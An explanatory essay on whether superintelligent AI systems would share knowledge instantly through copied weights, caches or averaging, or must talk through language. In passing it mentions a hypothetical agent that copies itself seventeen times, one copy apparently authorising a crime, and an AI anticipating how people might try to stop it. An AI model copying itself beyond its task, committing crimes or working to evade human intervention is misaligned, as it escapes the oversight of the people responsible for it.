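# Whether superintelligent AI systems would share knowledge instantly or have to communicate through language

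## What sharing knowledge means for an AI system

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. These numbers are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file gets a system that behaves like the original. People cannot copy a brain this way, and in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that this is part of the reason they have teaching and language. Machines that can transfer data or states of computation directly have less need for teaching and language, so Griffiths thinks AI systems might well lack them.

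People disagree about whether superintelligent AI systems, meaning those that far outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task, would share knowledge instantly. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) write in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* that, for the most part, each AI has to "carve up the world from scratch" and cannot share its knowledge fluidly. A stronger claim is that separate learners would form different concepts and so would have to explain themselves in language. Friston and colleagues allow an exception for copies of one large model that have each been trained a little further, and much of the disagreement is about which systems that exception would cover.

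Suppose a company runs two instances of one model, each a running copy with its own context and memory. One spends a month in a hospital's billing office and finds that a certain insurer rejects any claim with the dates in the wrong order. The other spends the month in a warehouse and becomes good at telling, from small changes in delivery times, which supplier is about to fail. The company now wants each instance to know what the other learned. The insurer's rule fits in a sentence, but the warehouse skill may not, and how the company has to transfer it depends on where the skill is stored.

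### Weights, activations and notes

The learned numbers are the network's weights, and they determine how it responds to any input. They take up a large but manageable amount of space. The largest of the six open models in the *K2-Horizon* release (2026) has 375 billion weights in a 758-gigabyte file, or about two bytes per weight.

Training sets the weights. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output falls from the wanted one (the loss, L), and works out for every weight w which way a small change would reduce that loss. Then it moves each weight slightly in that direction:

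new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Each such adjustment is called a gradient step, and training a large model takes a great many of them. Developers usually freeze the weights afterwards, so every instance runs on the same weights until someone trains the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning writes new facts "into the bits that already hold the model", as *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) puts it, rather than into separate storage. Training the model on the warehouse skill therefore changes weights that it also uses for everything else it can do.

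Activations are the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes one input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each layer also computes "key" vectors for every token, which work as an index, and "value" vectors, which hold the information itself. The model stores both in the KV cache and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier text (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The cache is a rich record of how the model has interpreted a conversation, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

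An instance with frozen weights can still learn in a weaker sense, from text in its context, the material it can consult while it works. Agents already keep files of notes for later sessions. This works well for facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts that no model could have encountered, such as a metal that melts when cooled. Under lenient grading, their model answered 4% of questions correctly without the relevant fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise found that models on average generalise new information better from context than from fine-tuning.

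However, context has a fixed size, and some learning may be impossible to convey in writing. An essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), an interview show hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, compares note-taking by AI systems to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and leave, then giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. Patel argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker's music on the first try. A language model starts with far more relevant background than a child with a saxophone, but notes do look weakest for skills that, like playing an instrument, are learned through practice.

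If the two instances in the example learned by taking notes, the company can share whatever the notes capture by swapping the files. If it instead trained each instance on its own month of work, it now has two different sets of weights. Copying the hospital instance's weights over the warehouse instance's would produce two billing experts and erase the warehouse skill. Claims that AI systems can "just copy" what they know often confuse duplicating one learner with combining what two have learned.

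### Who is sharing, and through what

Identical copies run the same weights and differ only in context. A company that serves many conversations from one model at once is running identical copies. Diverged copies started from the same weights but were then trained on different data, like the hospital and warehouse instances after a month of separate training.

A successor is a later model meant to replace an earlier one. Successors are often larger or built differently, but some inherit their predecessor's weights. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came from further training of Kimi K3 at the same size of 2.8 trillion parameters. For sharing knowledge, a model like that is a diverged copy of its predecessor.

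Independently trained models, such as a Claude model from Anthropic and a GPT model from OpenAI, start from different random weights and share no ancestor. They may still be more alike than this suggests. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel observes that today's few prominent models resemble one another because their developers trained them on roughly the same data. He expects more variety once systems learn from their own separate experience.

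Knowledge can pass between any two of these systems through four channels. An engineer can copy weights outright or merge them. The simplest way to merge two models is to average each weight in one with its counterpart in the other, but this only works if the weights have counterparts. In networks trained from different random starts, weights at the same position don't necessarily do the same job, and networks of different shapes don't even have matching positions.

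Training on outputs, or distillation, requires much less, because the two models' internals don't need to have anything in common. One model produces answers, or its probabilities for each next word, and the other takes gradient steps until it imitates them.

Passing activations, or latent communication, means sending a model's cached keys and values (the KV cache) or similar internal data instead of words. Beckmann and Butlin point out that keys and values have meaning only relative to the model that computed them, so when a conversation moves to a different model, the new model normally has to process the whole transcript again. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears its caches after every weight update, even a small one, so that no cache mixes tokens encoded under different versions of the weights. Some methods do let different models share caches. *Draft-KV*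 (2026) describes an earlier method, DroidSpeak, that reuses caches between models of the same architecture by recomputing selected layers, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains an interface that converts caches between models of different sizes and families.

The remaining channel, language, is the most general. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes text as the one representation that all models share, but also as a "lossy projection of a much richer internal state". Any information a model did not put into words does not reach the reader.

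| Relation | Copying or merging weights | Training on outputs | Passing activations | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Nothing to merge: the weights already match | Yes | Yes, unchanged | Yes |
| Diverged copies | Copying replaces the receiver's own learning; merging is possible | Yes | Yes, with some recomputing | Yes |
| Successor | Merging only if it inherited weights and design | Yes | With a trained converter, unless the two are close relatives | Yes |
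| Independently trained models | Copying replaces the receiver entirely; plain averaging has no matching parts to work on | Yes | With a trained converter | Yes |

A "yes" here means only that nothing rules the channel out. How much gets through is an empirical matter.

### What "instantly" can mean

When people say that AI systems would share knowledge instantly, they may mean that the data would arrive quickly (transmission), that the receiver could quickly use it together with the rest of its knowledge (integration), or that nothing would get lost or garbled (accuracy). In practice, systems can achieve some of these without the others.

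Transmission is already very fast. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, built a system that sends updated weights for trillion-parameter models from 256 training processors to 128 others in about 1.3 seconds, where earlier systems took tens to hundreds of seconds. Most of that time is spent reassembling the weights and waiting for other machines. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), moving 260 gigabytes over the network takes about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but a full update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software has to gather, convert and load the weights. Caches can also be sent quickly. Licker and colleagues run a production service in which one machine processes the prompt and sends the cache to another with the same model, which writes the reply. The transfer overlaps almost entirely with the computation, so it adds little delay.

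In each of these cases, the receiver has nothing to integrate because it either copies all of the sender's weights or already has them. Bandwidth, the number of bits a channel carries per second, measures only transmission, as does Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of the bit rates of people and digital copies.

The delay tends to appear when a model has to combine a new fact with others it already has. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters on altered facts, for instance that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts 97 to 100% of the time. But when they were asked two-step questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country, and couldn't reason in writing first, they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 51 to 54% for the same kind of question built from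 facts they already had.

Shi traced the failure to where fine-tuning puts the fact. Fine-tuning makes "Japan" the model's answer near the output of the network, but the step that looks up the head of state uses the country represented in the middle layers, which is still the old one. When Shi replaced the activations there with the model's own representation of Japan, most of the missing ability came back. A training method based on this finding reached 62 to 71%, better than the models did with their own knowledge. I think this supports the optimists about sharing, because the obstacle was a fixable fault in how the fact was written into the model. But the fix was designed for single facts about entities the model already knew. *MedKIT* (2026), a test of how models absorb medical knowledge, found the same gap with other editing methods, which produced strong gains on the updated fact itself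 but little improvement on tasks that require combining it with other facts.

An AI system that learns from many others also has to retain what it learned from the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. When each fact came as a repeated statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When each came as 24 varied examples (rewordings, questions and answers, consequences), it answered 46% correctly. The improvement came from varying the examples for the later facts; varying those for the earlier fact had no clear protective effect. The forgetting was also incomplete. When the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase training had produced in the likelihood of the original statement. The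 models were small and there were only twenty facts, so the percentages will not carry over to the best current systems.

Channels also differ in accuracy. A copied file is exact. Notes between identical copies take longer to produce and are easy to understand, but they can leave out something important. Patel gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which compresses a long session into a summary when its context fills up. Afterwards, it often reverses an improvement that took effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. The weights are the same before and after, so a difference in concepts can't be the cause.

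### Why the answer matters

How AI systems share knowledge could affect how quickly they improve. In a 2025 essay, Patel argued that once models can learn on the job, copies spread across the economy could "amalgamate their learnings", so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He argued that such a system might quickly become superintelligent with no further progress in algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this might be much slower if learning efficiently from experience takes a lot of computing power.

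The argument also depends on pooling working. In later predictions, Patel acknowledges that merging many customers' versions of the weights back into a main model is different from updating one customer's version, and may be harder, though he expects developers to solve it. In the same piece, he gives an economic reason why individuals may not get their own versions. A set of weights runs efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at once, so a person running a private version alone might need a hundred times as much computing. If that is right, large organisations will have most of the diverged copies, while individual users will mostly share one set of weights and differ only in their notes.

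The other reason concerns how many minds there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, after which one of the eighteen appears to have authorised a crime. They could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. A court that wants to deter the wrongdoer has to know which of the copies are part of it. Individuals that can be cloned or forked are also hard to count when estimating how many digital minds will exist, which is partly why *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting computation instead.

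Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell one mind from two. Roman Yampolskiy, in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), considers a standard on which a single unique fact makes two minds distinct. Two instances would then become distinct as soon as they read different messages, which seems too fine a distinction to be of use to a court. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the entity we talk with to the thread of memory in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin put more weight on the activations. If a different model takes over halfway through a conversation, it rebuilds every internal state using its own representations, and they conclude that one mind has probably succeeded another. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern, which would mean that even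 perfect sharing does not settle how many candidates there are. Friston and colleagues leave it open whether a network of agents that share their beliefs would amount to a new, collective mind.

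## The case that copies could share what they learn almost at once

The best-known argument for fast sharing comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. It starts from the fact that a digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so a model with the same weights will behave the same way on any machine that can run it. Hinton notes in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. In return, the model is "immortal", because if one machine breaks, the stored weights will run on another.

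The alternative is to let each piece of hardware learn to use its own quirks. Analogue chips could do this on very little power, as brains do, but the connection strengths learned on one chip would be of little use on any other. Hinton calls this computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. An older machine's knowledge could be passed on only by training a younger one to mimic its outputs, and in Hinton's words, "education is a slow and painful process".

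In a June 2026 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes many digital copies of one model running on different machines and seeing different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it saw. All the copies then change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants", so each benefits from the experience of all the others. Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, and usually contrasts this with the about 100 bits in a spoken sentence. In another excerpt from the interview, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton recalls always assuming that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, then realising that digital systems already had something "much better than our brains".

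The first premise describes today's computers, but engineers could build them differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, lists analogue computing as a possible change of direction for AI and says it could in principle be more energy efficient. A superintelligence that ran on such hardware to save power might lose the ability to share knowledge by averaging.

### What averaging does

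Suppose k copies all have the same weights w. Copy i studies its own batch of data and computes a gradient gᵢ, the ∂L/∂w of the training rule given earlier. The copies then all take the same step:

new w = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Suppose identical copies of a model each compute a gradient on a different batch of data, and every copy then updates its weights using the average of those gradients. If the batches are the same size, each copy takes exactly the step that a single copy would have taken after studying all the batches itself, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. The copies are still identical afterwards. Engineers call this data-parallel training, and developers use it for nearly all large models.

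Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging weight changes and sometimes, as in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), of averaging the weights themselves. The two methods give the same result if the copies began with the same weights.

Hinton says that averaging is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This is right as a description of training, since no single processor could get through that much text in a reasonable time. But a thousand copies that average after every step never have time to become different, so they are better described as one learner reading many texts at once than as a thousand learners sharing what they learn. The hospital and warehouse instances from the earlier example each learned for a month before anyone tried to combine them, and the equation above doesn't cover that case. Once a copy has taken many steps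 alone, it computes its gradients from different weights than the others do, and the average of the results may not match what one learner would have reached by studying everything.

Averaging also dilutes what any one copy learns. If one copy out of a thousand learns about the insurer that rejects misordered dates, and the other 999 see nothing relevant, the average contains a thousandth of the change that copy computed. This does little harm in ordinary training, because useful facts tend to recur in the data. It matters more for rare lessons, which are often the ones most worth passing on. Engineers could give the change more weight or show the same example to every copy, but they would need some way to decide which lessons to treat this way.

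### Memories, skills and recordings

Other writers have argued for fast sharing without relying on averaged weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Bostrom says that memories could be transferred directly only between systems that represent them in a standard format. This would exclude the first emulations of human brains, because each brain develops its own way of encoding ideas. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, includes a similar restriction, saying that digital minds could share memories "at least for some forms of AI".

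Bostrom's picture of copies sharing what they learn almost at once suits a program that keeps its knowledge in a database. It suits a neural network less well, because the network's weights have no separate place for new facts. Today's agents come closest to it when they swap files of notes, and the format doesn't stop identical copies from reading each other's files.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguishes copying a whole mind from copying part of one. Raising a human worker takes two or three decades and costs more than $200,000 in the United States, while copying a digital worker requires only the hardware to run the copy. If skills come in self-contained modules, one mind could master a skill and give the module to all the others. At the extreme, a population might keep most of its skills in a few shared modules, and each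 member would learn very little for itself.

How far digital minds could share skills this way depends on whether a skill can be separated from the rest of a mind, and Sotala says that most of these advantages shrink if digital minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify. The evidence from neural networks is mixed so far. Engineers can train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for one task and attach it to a model whose other weights stay fixed, which makes the adapter a kind of skill module. But an adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on, so this is another case of sharing between closely related models.

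Sotala also expects digital minds to misunderstand each other less. Sotala uses an account of language in which each person maps words onto a private space of concepts, and people misunderstand each other when their mappings differ. Copies would rarely have this problem because their concepts would be very similar. Minds with different concepts could use a specialised module that simulates how a wide range of listeners might interpret a message, then adds caveats to rule out the wrong readings. These minds would still have to communicate through language, as the opposing view holds, though they might become very good at it.

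In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider a much closer connection, in which two brains communicate as directly as the two halves of one brain. In their example, an economist joins minds with a physicist. Some phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only a person with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but first they would have to know that the explanation was worth the time, and faster speech wouldn't help them know that. Sotala and Valpola argue that joined minds would notice the resemblance with little effort.

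This is a better argument for direct sharing than any bit rate, because it concerns knowledge that nobody thinks to ask for. But it depends on a network combining the things it knows. In Shi's experiments, models that could repeat a newly trained fact almost perfectly often failed to combine it with facts they already had.

Sotala and Valpola also suggest how minds could share knowledge without starting from a common format. They argue that the cortex runs much the same learning procedure everywhere and can adapt to unfamiliar signals. When experimenters rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. An artificial extension of the cortex might therefore learn to exchange information with a person's brain, and then connect that person to others with similar extensions. If this works, systems that are not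 copies could also share knowledge quickly, but they would first have to spend time learning each other's signals. The ferret evidence also comes from brains that were still developing.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the most recent full statement of the case in *From AGI to ASI*. They point out that an AI system's memory can be copied along with its code, so a developer can back up an experienced instance, pause it, or start as many duplicates as a job needs. They add that any AI system can record what it saw and did for others to replay and train on, but only "homogeneous" instances can exchange the learning signal itself, such as averaged gradients.

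Recordings therefore avoid the problem of format, so a company could give the warehouse instance's logs to a model from a different developer. The new model would have to repeat the learning, which takes longer than transferring the logs.

A model can also learn the wrong thing from recordings. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose the warehouse logs show an agent switching to a backup supplier after a phone call that isn't in the logs. A model trained on them learns that switches tend to accompany failures of the main supplier. If it later switches for no good reason, it may treat the switch as evidence that the main supplier is failing. The original agent would not make this mistake, because it knew why it had switched.

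### How much knowledge is in a trillion bits

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second can move them in 40 seconds. Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured 17 spoken languages in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019) and found that they all convey information at around 39 bits a second. At that rate, Hinton's 100-bit sentence takes about two and a half seconds to say. Speech is about ten billion times slower than the network link, and would take about 13,000 years to convey 16 trillion bits.

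However, a model's weights take up many more bits than the knowledge they store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits it would take to specify them. Their models stored about 2 bits of fact per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 made little difference to how much they stored, so at least half of the bits in the 16-bit file held no facts.

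In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can only be memorised. They estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 barely raised that figure. Both groups worked with much smaller models than today's largest, and neither measured skills. If the results carry over, a trillion weights can hold between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits, which would take 1,600 to 2,900 years to recite.

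Even after that correction, the comparison is lopsided, but it still counts everything the model knows. A copy that receives an update already has nearly all of that knowledge and needs only what the sender has learned since the two last matched. Suppose a month's work has taught one copy enough to fill a handbook of 100,000 words. A person would need about 11 hours to read it aloud, which at 39 bits a second comes to 1.6 million bits. Sending the full set of weights instead would take ten million bits for every bit of new information.

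| What has to cross | Bits | At 400 gigabits a second | At 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, as stored | 16 trillion | 40 seconds | 13,000 years |
| The facts they can hold, at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.6 trillion | 9 seconds | 2,900 years |
| The facts they can hold, at 2 bits per weight | 2 trillion | 5 seconds | 1,600 years |
| A handbook of new knowledge | 1.6 million | A few millionths of a second | 11 hours |

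The last column is also the wrong one to use for AI systems, because they don't communicate at the speed of human speech. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish the handbook in a little over 20 minutes, and several instances could each write a chapter. Reading is even faster, and Genewein and colleagues note that current models take in several books in seconds. So for knowledge that a copy can put into words, sending the weights takes 40 seconds and writing it all down takes perhaps 20 minutes. That is an advantage of about thirtyfold, rather than the ten billion that comes from comparing machines with people.

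If a copy cannot put what it knows into words, however, extra time spent writing may not help at all. The warehouse instance's feel for failing suppliers might be knowledge of this kind. Much of the advantage of sharing weights probably comes from transferring such knowledge, but no one has a good estimate of how much of what an AI system learns falls into this category.

The 40 seconds also covers only one exchange. Exact averaging requires an exchange after every step, so a training run of 100,000 steps over this single link would need 46 days for communication alone. Training clusters avoid this by using many links at once, as Licker and colleagues' system did. Even so, Genewein and colleagues list communication between chips among the possible limits on further growth, since moving data can take longer than computing. Copies scattered across hospitals and warehouses would have far slower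 connections than machines in one data centre, so they would have to exchange updates less often.

### How alike the copies have to be

These arguments differ in how similar the systems must be. Hinton's Bristol abstract specifies "exactly the same neural network", and exact averaging also requires the copies to have identical weights before each step. Bostrom requires a common format for memories. Sotala's point about misunderstanding requires only similar concepts, which two systems might have even with no weights in common.

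The strictest version contains a tension, because copies have something to teach each other only if they have learned different things, and a neural network learns different things by changing its weights in different ways. Averaging the copies' weights can then produce a wrong answer. Suppose a network's answer is the product of two weights, and the right answer is 4. Training gives one copy weights of 4 and 1 and the other weights of 1 and 4. Both copies are correct, but averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, and an answer of 6.25. Frequent averaging would prevent this by keeping the copies from drifting so far apart, and experiments on merging show that real copies can often train separately for some time and still average well.

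The argument is strongest for copies that share one owner, have fast connections and synchronise regularly. It is much weaker for two superintelligent systems from different developers, because there is no reason to expect their weights to correspond. Those systems could still copy each other's files, train on each other's recordings, or talk, but none of these is the process Hinton describes. His account of mortal machines, in which a learner can only imitate a teacher's outputs, may describe their situation better.

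### What sharing would do to individuality

Copies that shared this closely might not remain separate individuals. Under Hinton's scheme, they would have the same weights after every exchange and would differ only in their current tasks and contexts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that superintelligent systems might form one or more "super-collectives", each with a very large number of similar members that share knowledge continuously and cooperate closely. They compare this to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* whose members have no separate will.

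Sotala and Valpola think merging would come in degrees. In the lightest form, two minds exchange information now and then, or one receives the other's memories but keeps its own way of thinking. In the fullest, they share a single stream of conscious thought, which would reverse what happens when surgeons cut the connection between the halves of a brain. In between, several streams of thought might draw on one store of memories, somewhat like the "mindplex" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has described. Sotala and Valpola suggest that over time the borders of personal identity "may become loose or even unnecessary".

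Some minds might welcome merging because each could then be sure that the other was committed to their shared goal. Groups of people never quite solve this problem of trust. Sotala describes a related idea from Carl Shulman about uploads, which are human minds moved into software. An upload with many copies might accept the deletion of one as long as others survived, and together the copies would form a "superorganism". Sotala doesn't think copying guarantees such cooperation. Uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, and many copies that each looked after its own interests could simply drive down their wages.

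Close sharing may also have intellectual drawbacks. Human organisations do better than individuals partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain in the same way. They also report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people form deep models and general abstractions because they can communicate so little. On this view, a mind without this limit might never learn to compress what it knows into ideas that others can use, or might compress it very differently from people.

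The economist and the physicist could gain from joining minds because each spent years learning what the other did not. Copies that averaged everything from the start would each know both subjects but would have no second point of view to consult. Genewein and colleagues consider another possible society, in which highly varied specialists organise themselves through something like a market. Its members would keep their differences and would need some way to communicate across them.

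## The case that minds would grow apart and have to talk

On the opposing view, any AI systems that learn separately will end up as varied specialists that have to explain themselves to one another, whether or not anyone plans it. No single author has set out the whole argument, but its parts appear in several places. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Each learner makes its own categories. Things resemble one another in many ways, and the world does not settle which resemblances should define a kind.
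2. Learners with different experience make different categories.
3. One learner's internal data, such as its activations, mean nothing to a learner with other categories.
4. Two such learners therefore need a shared language.
5. Language is slow and ambiguous, so they will share what they know slowly and with errors.

Suppose the hospital and warehouse instances each learn, during their month apart, to recognise when something is late. In the hospital's billing office, a claim is late once its deadline has passed. In the warehouse, a delivery is late if it breaks the supplier's usual pattern, so one that arrives a day early is late if the supplier normally delivers three days early. If the warehouse instance sends its activations for "late", the hospital instance will supposedly misread them, and if it sends the word instead, the hospital instance will take it to mean a missed deadline. The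 warehouse instance therefore has to spend time explaining what it means by "late".

### Why direct transfer might fail

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks whether a system that thinks like a human would need language at all. He suggests that individuals with nearly identical internal details might communicate by transferring low-level patterns of activity. But he guesses that this stops working as soon as their experiences differ, and that they then need "some form of general intermediate representation or language".

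Wolfram gives no argument for the guess, and if "experience" includes everything a system encounters, today's models are a counterexample. Two instances of a model with frozen weights can have different conversations and still use each other's KV caches exactly, because their weights remain identical. The guess is more plausible if "experience" means training. Even then, transfer may get worse gradually instead of failing at once, since DroidSpeak can reuse part of a cache between different models of one architecture.

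The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in late 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave all others behind, or whether many AIs would improve together by trading knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky expected one to pull ahead, partly because he thought AIs would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", meaning what a system has learned from its data rather than the data themselves.

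His example is an apple. Two AIs see one for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". If they looked at the same apple at the same time, they could identify a concept that both had in mind and start building a common language from there.

Yudkowsky said that this problem arises even when both minds run the same source code. A neural network's source code is the program that builds and trains it, which is separate from its weights. His two AIs are like independently trained models, so the example doesn't apply to identical copies. He thought different designs would make the problem much worse. He had looked over the designs that researchers presented at conferences on general AI, and he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading cognitive content directly.

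Yudkowsky also made exceptions. Systems of one design might trade content if their designers built them for it, and sufficiently sophisticated minds could trade abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm. He expected sharing to become harder at first as AIs grew more sophisticated, then easier, and said translation problems seemed less likely to stop superintelligences in the long run. The apple example was about AIs that had not yet become superintelligent, so using it to show that superintelligent systems would have to talk goes further than he did.

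### Different codes and different categories

*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) makes a similar point in machine-learning terms. It defines communication as linking different encodings of the same concept through a shared dictionary. Outsiders usually can't access a system's encodings of abstract concepts, and "even if accessible they are not meaningful to share". A dictionary can emerge only if the systems observe the same things at the same time, each in its own way. But some simple concepts, such as a pixel's position in an image, are easy to share between people and trained models.

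This account and the apple example both concern two codes for the same concept. Suppose two AIs separate apples from pears in exactly the same way but use different patterns of activations for "apple". Let a(x) be the list of d numbers that the first AI uses for an object x, and b(x) the list that the second uses. In the simplest case, a fixed table of numbers M converts one code into the other:

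b(x) = M · a(x)

An engineer who shows both AIs d suitably varied objects can solve for M. M then also converts the codes for other objects, at machine speed and without words. Real networks may need a more complicated converter, but the principle is the same, and the receiver can interpret the raw data once someone builds the converter.

Different categories are a harder problem. If the first AI has one category for all late deliveries, and the second distinguishes lateness that predicts bankruptcy from lateness caused by bad weather, no table can recover a distinction that the first AI never made. The second AI can still send its knowledge to the first, but the first has to learn the distinction before it can use that knowledge. The apple example shows that separate learners will have different codes, but the claim that a converter could never be enough also requires showing that their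 categories differ. Philosophers have long argued about how far translation can succeed between different sets of categories.

### Who makes the categories

The claim about categories appears most clearly in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (Jilk, 2017), a paper about an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a more intelligent successor. Jilk argues that an AI could keep this going without human help only if it had a faculty of concepts and words that worked much like the human one.

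In this account, words are discrete symbols, while the "semantic contents" behind them are graded, overlapping and built up through perception and action. The two activate each other. A person who walks past a bank may think of the word "bank", then of a mortgage, then of the smell of an old marble lobby. Hearing the word can also bring the building to mind.

Jilk argues that AIs need this faculty because people have stored most of their knowledge in words and diagrams, and does not say that AIs need it to talk to one another. An AI that read every equation in physics would find the speed of light in many of them, but to use those equations it would have to know what light is, recognise it in the sun and in lightning, and understand the instruments that measure it. Without concepts to connect the words to the world, it would have to rediscover much of human science before it could build better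 computers, and it would be bad at predicting how people might try to stop it.

Jilk writes that "it is cognition that constructs and ascribes categories". He contrasts this with the view that objects naturally belong to distinct kinds, but leaves a thorough argument against that view for elsewhere. Jilk still accepts that our terms refer to real clusters of features in the world, and denies only that these are the sole way to divide up experience. If the clusters are real, separate learners have good reason to find many of the same ones. They would probably agree about what an apple is, but might disagree about what makes a supplier unreliable, because the evidence is thinner and the best grouping depends on what the learner is trying to do.

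Jilk therefore states the first step of the argument and comes close to the second, since semantic contents that grow out of experience would presumably differ between systems with different experiences. Jilk makes only a narrower claim about sharing internal data, which is that a new version of a program sometimes can't use the old version's data. Jilk wrote in 2017 that developers who abruptly enlarge a neural network in practice retrain it from scratch, because nobody knows the right starting weights for the new units. Small additions do less damage if the network has time to absorb them. Researchers have since tested whether networks can grow without such retraining.

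A successor could also use the "compatibility modes" Jilk describes, in which a new system runs old data through special code or an emulation of the old system. This is slow and gives only limited access to the new system's abilities, but it would let a superintelligence consult what its predecessor knew without needing an explanation in words.

The argument needs other sources for its remaining claims: that coexisting systems with different experience cannot read each other's internal data, that they therefore need language, and that language would slow them down. Jilk leans the other way, suggesting that a superintelligence could have connections to similar systems "much tighter than the linguistic, emotional, and physical channels" that people share, and so a weaker sense of being an individual. Jilk also allows that the faculty for concepts and words might be only one module in a mind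 that did most of its thinking another way.

More recent work gives another reason to doubt that categories would diverge far. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues, somewhat as Jilk does, that language may be the key to more general AI. Language represents abstract concepts such as exact numbers compactly, and anyone who learns a language also learns many abstractions that a culture has developed over time. A model that learns from human text inherits many of its categories this way, so models trained on much the same text would diverge mainly through what they learn afterwards.

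### Whether they would need words, and what words would cost

Even if one system can't use another's raw activations, they might not need to talk. They could use a trained converter, or one could send recordings and let the other repeat the learning. Yudkowsky himself noted that as computing gets cheaper, it becomes easier to share the data and have each system do its own learning. Wolfram's phrase "intermediate representation or language" could also include a shared format that people wouldn't recognise as a language.

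Wolfram thinks the format would probably resemble language if people had to understand it. In his experience with software, graphical interfaces work for simple tasks, but the only realistic way to specify a complex process clearly is a language with sequential grammar, like his own Mathematica. He isn't sure why, but it may be because people are used to human languages, or because they seem able to attend to only one thing at a time. A machine need not share either trait. He also observes that ordinary language describes complicated patterns poorly, which is why his book relies so heavily on pictures.

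Friston and colleagues favour a common protocol as the *lingua franca* of AI. They doubt that human languages would work without modification, because agents trained to write prompts for language models often produce unintelligible strings. They take this as a sign that the models don't use English as people do. On this evidence, two AIs trying to communicate efficiently might start from English and move away from it.

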